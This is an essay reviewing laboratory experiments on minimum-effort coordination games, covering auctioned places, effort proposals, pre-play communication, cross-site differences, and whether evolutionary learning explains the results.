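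In *Bidding with money or action plans?*, Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016) ran that test with eight bidders, four places and the dollar payoffs. The minimum effort averaged 4.28 over 15 rounds, compared with 2.79 in ordinary groups of four (p = 0.09). Only 28 percent of the auction rounds reached the efficient outcome. Winners paid an average of 112 units for a place that earned them 91, so high prices were often not followed by payoffs that covered them.

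The learning model of Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *The Efficiency-Enhancing Effect of Auctioning the Right to Play*, does better here. They attribute the effect of auctions to uncertainty about other players and to learning, and they estimated that an auction might raise the minimum in this game without making play fully efficient. A new calculation shows why. If eight people's planned efforts follow a normal distribution and the four most optimistic win, the lowest winner is on average 0.15 standard deviations above the mean of all eight, while the lowest of four people picked at random is 1.03 standard deviations below it. So the auction removes the downward pull on effort but adds very little upward pull.

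Sherstyuk and colleagues also tried allocating places by promised effort instead of by money bids. All eight people proposed an effort, and the four with the highest proposals got to play and had to choose the effort they had proposed. The average minimum was 6.97. If everybody proposes 1, each person has an even chance of earning 70, for an expected 35. Anyone who instead proposes 2 is sure of a place and earns 60. The same incentive to propose one more than everyone else applies at every level below 7.

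When winners could revise their proposals afterwards, everyone still proposed 7 in every round, but the minimum averaged 5.33. Two of the five sessions were efficient immediately, and the other three had lower and more erratic minimums.

### Talking first

Those proposals were unreliable because people needed to make a high one to win a place. Players in the ordinary minimum-effort game have no such reason to exaggerate, because someone who intends to choose 4 gains nothing if the others raise their effort from 4 to 7.

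Simple messages help. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested them in a stag hunt that is as risky as a minimum-effort game at c = 0.8. Coordination failure was still considerable when one partner could send a message, but it disappeared when both could. Devetag and Ortmann also report that when Blume and Ortmann let players announce a number before choosing in van Huyck and colleagues' minimum and median games, play converged quickly on the best equilibrium.

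Talking changes players' starting beliefs, including their beliefs about what other players believe. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher gave groups of eight advice from earlier players, most of whom said to always choose 7. According to Chen and Chen, effort still fell when people received the advice privately, but reached the highest level when everyone knew that everyone had received it.

Brandts and Cooper studied firms with a manager and four workers, at an effort cost of a little over one half. After ten rounds without communication, managers in some firms could send messages to their workers, and in others the workers could also write back. Minimum effort was higher with one-way messages than with none, and higher still with two-way messages. This held even for firms that had fallen to zero effort. But large groups with randomly chosen leaders failed to reach high effort even after their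 leaders gave a speech.

### Groups that start high

Some groups start with higher efforts than others, before the experimenter changes anything. Riedl and colleagues report that Engelmann and Normann found Danish participants more likely to coordinate efficiently in groups of up to six, with mixed results in groups of nine. But only 7 of Gärtner and colleagues' 78 groups of four in Copenhagen reached the efficient equilibrium, so living in Denmark isn't enough. Their effort cost of 2/3 was higher than in the dollar game, which may explain some of the difference.

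Riedl and colleagues' own students in Maastricht were also unusual. In the fixed groups of eight, 64 percent chose 7 in the first round, about twice the share among van Huyck and colleagues' students in Texas. Three of these eight groups were coordinating on 7 between rounds 13 and 24, whereas all five of the groups of eight that Weber collected had reached a minimum of 1 by the fifth round. High starting efforts can't fully explain this, because even at 64 percent, all eight people choose 7 in the first round only 3 percent of the time. Some members must have raised their effort later. The students could look up every member's past choices, which may have let some of them lead by example.

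Location doesn't always matter. Sherstyuk and colleagues ran their sessions in Novosibirsk and Hawaii and found no significant differences.

### How common coordination failure is

In a 2003 survey, Colin Camerer listed "Coordination failure is common" among the basic conclusions of this research. Devetag and Ortmann quote that line at the start of their own survey, though they conclude that failure is probably the exception. They accept that large groups fall to low effort in the original game, but object that this game leaves out most of what people use to coordinate. They argue that adding communication, observation or repeated encounters makes an experiment more like ordinary life, and these changes tend to raise effort.

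This account convincingly explains why the early experiments failed, but it is much weaker as an estimate of how often coordination fails elsewhere. Researchers test remedies that they expect to work, so a long list of successes is little evidence of how often real groups have those remedies available. Successful firms don't settle the question either, because firms that failed to coordinate may no longer exist. Devetag and Ortmann concede that summarising experiments can hardly answer it. They would want researchers to agree on which factors matter and set their values from real cases, which they found almost nobody in the field had tried to do.

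Later experiments have also cast doubt on some of the remedies that Devetag and Ortmann list. They include longer games, based on Berninghaus and Ehrhart's experiment, but Gärtner and colleagues later found no such effect. Berninghaus and Ehrhart also reported that more detailed feedback improved coordination, which Engelmann and Normann's results call into question. Camerer's statement remains accurate for large groups whose members can neither talk nor choose their partners. When people can do either, the evidence better supports Devetag and Ortmann.

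### What evolution without foresight cannot produce

Players could achieve several of these successes by copying others, without foresight or communication. Once people lose their partners or their place in the game for low effort, it earns less than high effort, so players who copied high earners would raise their effort. Copying could also keep a growing group at effort 7, as long as newcomers see what the existing members do. The exclusions that lowered the excluder's own earnings are harder to explain this way, because selection on immediate payoffs would discourage them.

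Public advice is a clearer problem for the idea that people react only to payoffs and to what they have seen themselves. If so, players with private advice and players with public advice should behave alike, because they faced the same payoffs and could read the same recommendations. The two groups differed in how much each player knew about what the others had read.

Some of Weber's groups also adjusted their effort in anticipation of changes. In one session, members came to expect the minimum to fall by 1 whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their effort in advance. In one of the sessions with a manager, all 12 people ended up following a more elaborate rule, in which the minimum dropped each time the group grew and rose by exactly 1 in every round when it didn't. The minimum can rise only if everyone choosing it moves higher in the same round, which neither copying nor a best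 reply to the last round would bring about.

An experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, described by Devetag and Ortmann, is the hardest to reconcile with theories that predict low effort when c is above 1/2. Members of a group of eight played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. The risky choice paid 1 if both players made it and 0 otherwise. The safe choice paid an amount between 0 and 1, which plays the role of c, and the experimenters drew a new amount each round. They also scrambled the labels of the choices so that players couldn't rely on repeating or copying an action.

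When c was above 1/2, players made the risky choice 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent in the last ten. Devetag and Ortmann suspect it helped that players knew they would keep meeting the same seven people and had many rounds in which the risky choice was also the safer bet.

Evolution could in principle act on general rules instead of single actions. Some players might always try for the best joint outcome, while others do so only when c is below 1/2. The two rules differ only in rounds with a higher c, where the safe choice earns 0.75 on average. With 65 percent of partners making the risky choice, the first rule earns 0.65 in those rounds. Selection should therefore have favoured the second rule, but the students favoured the first.
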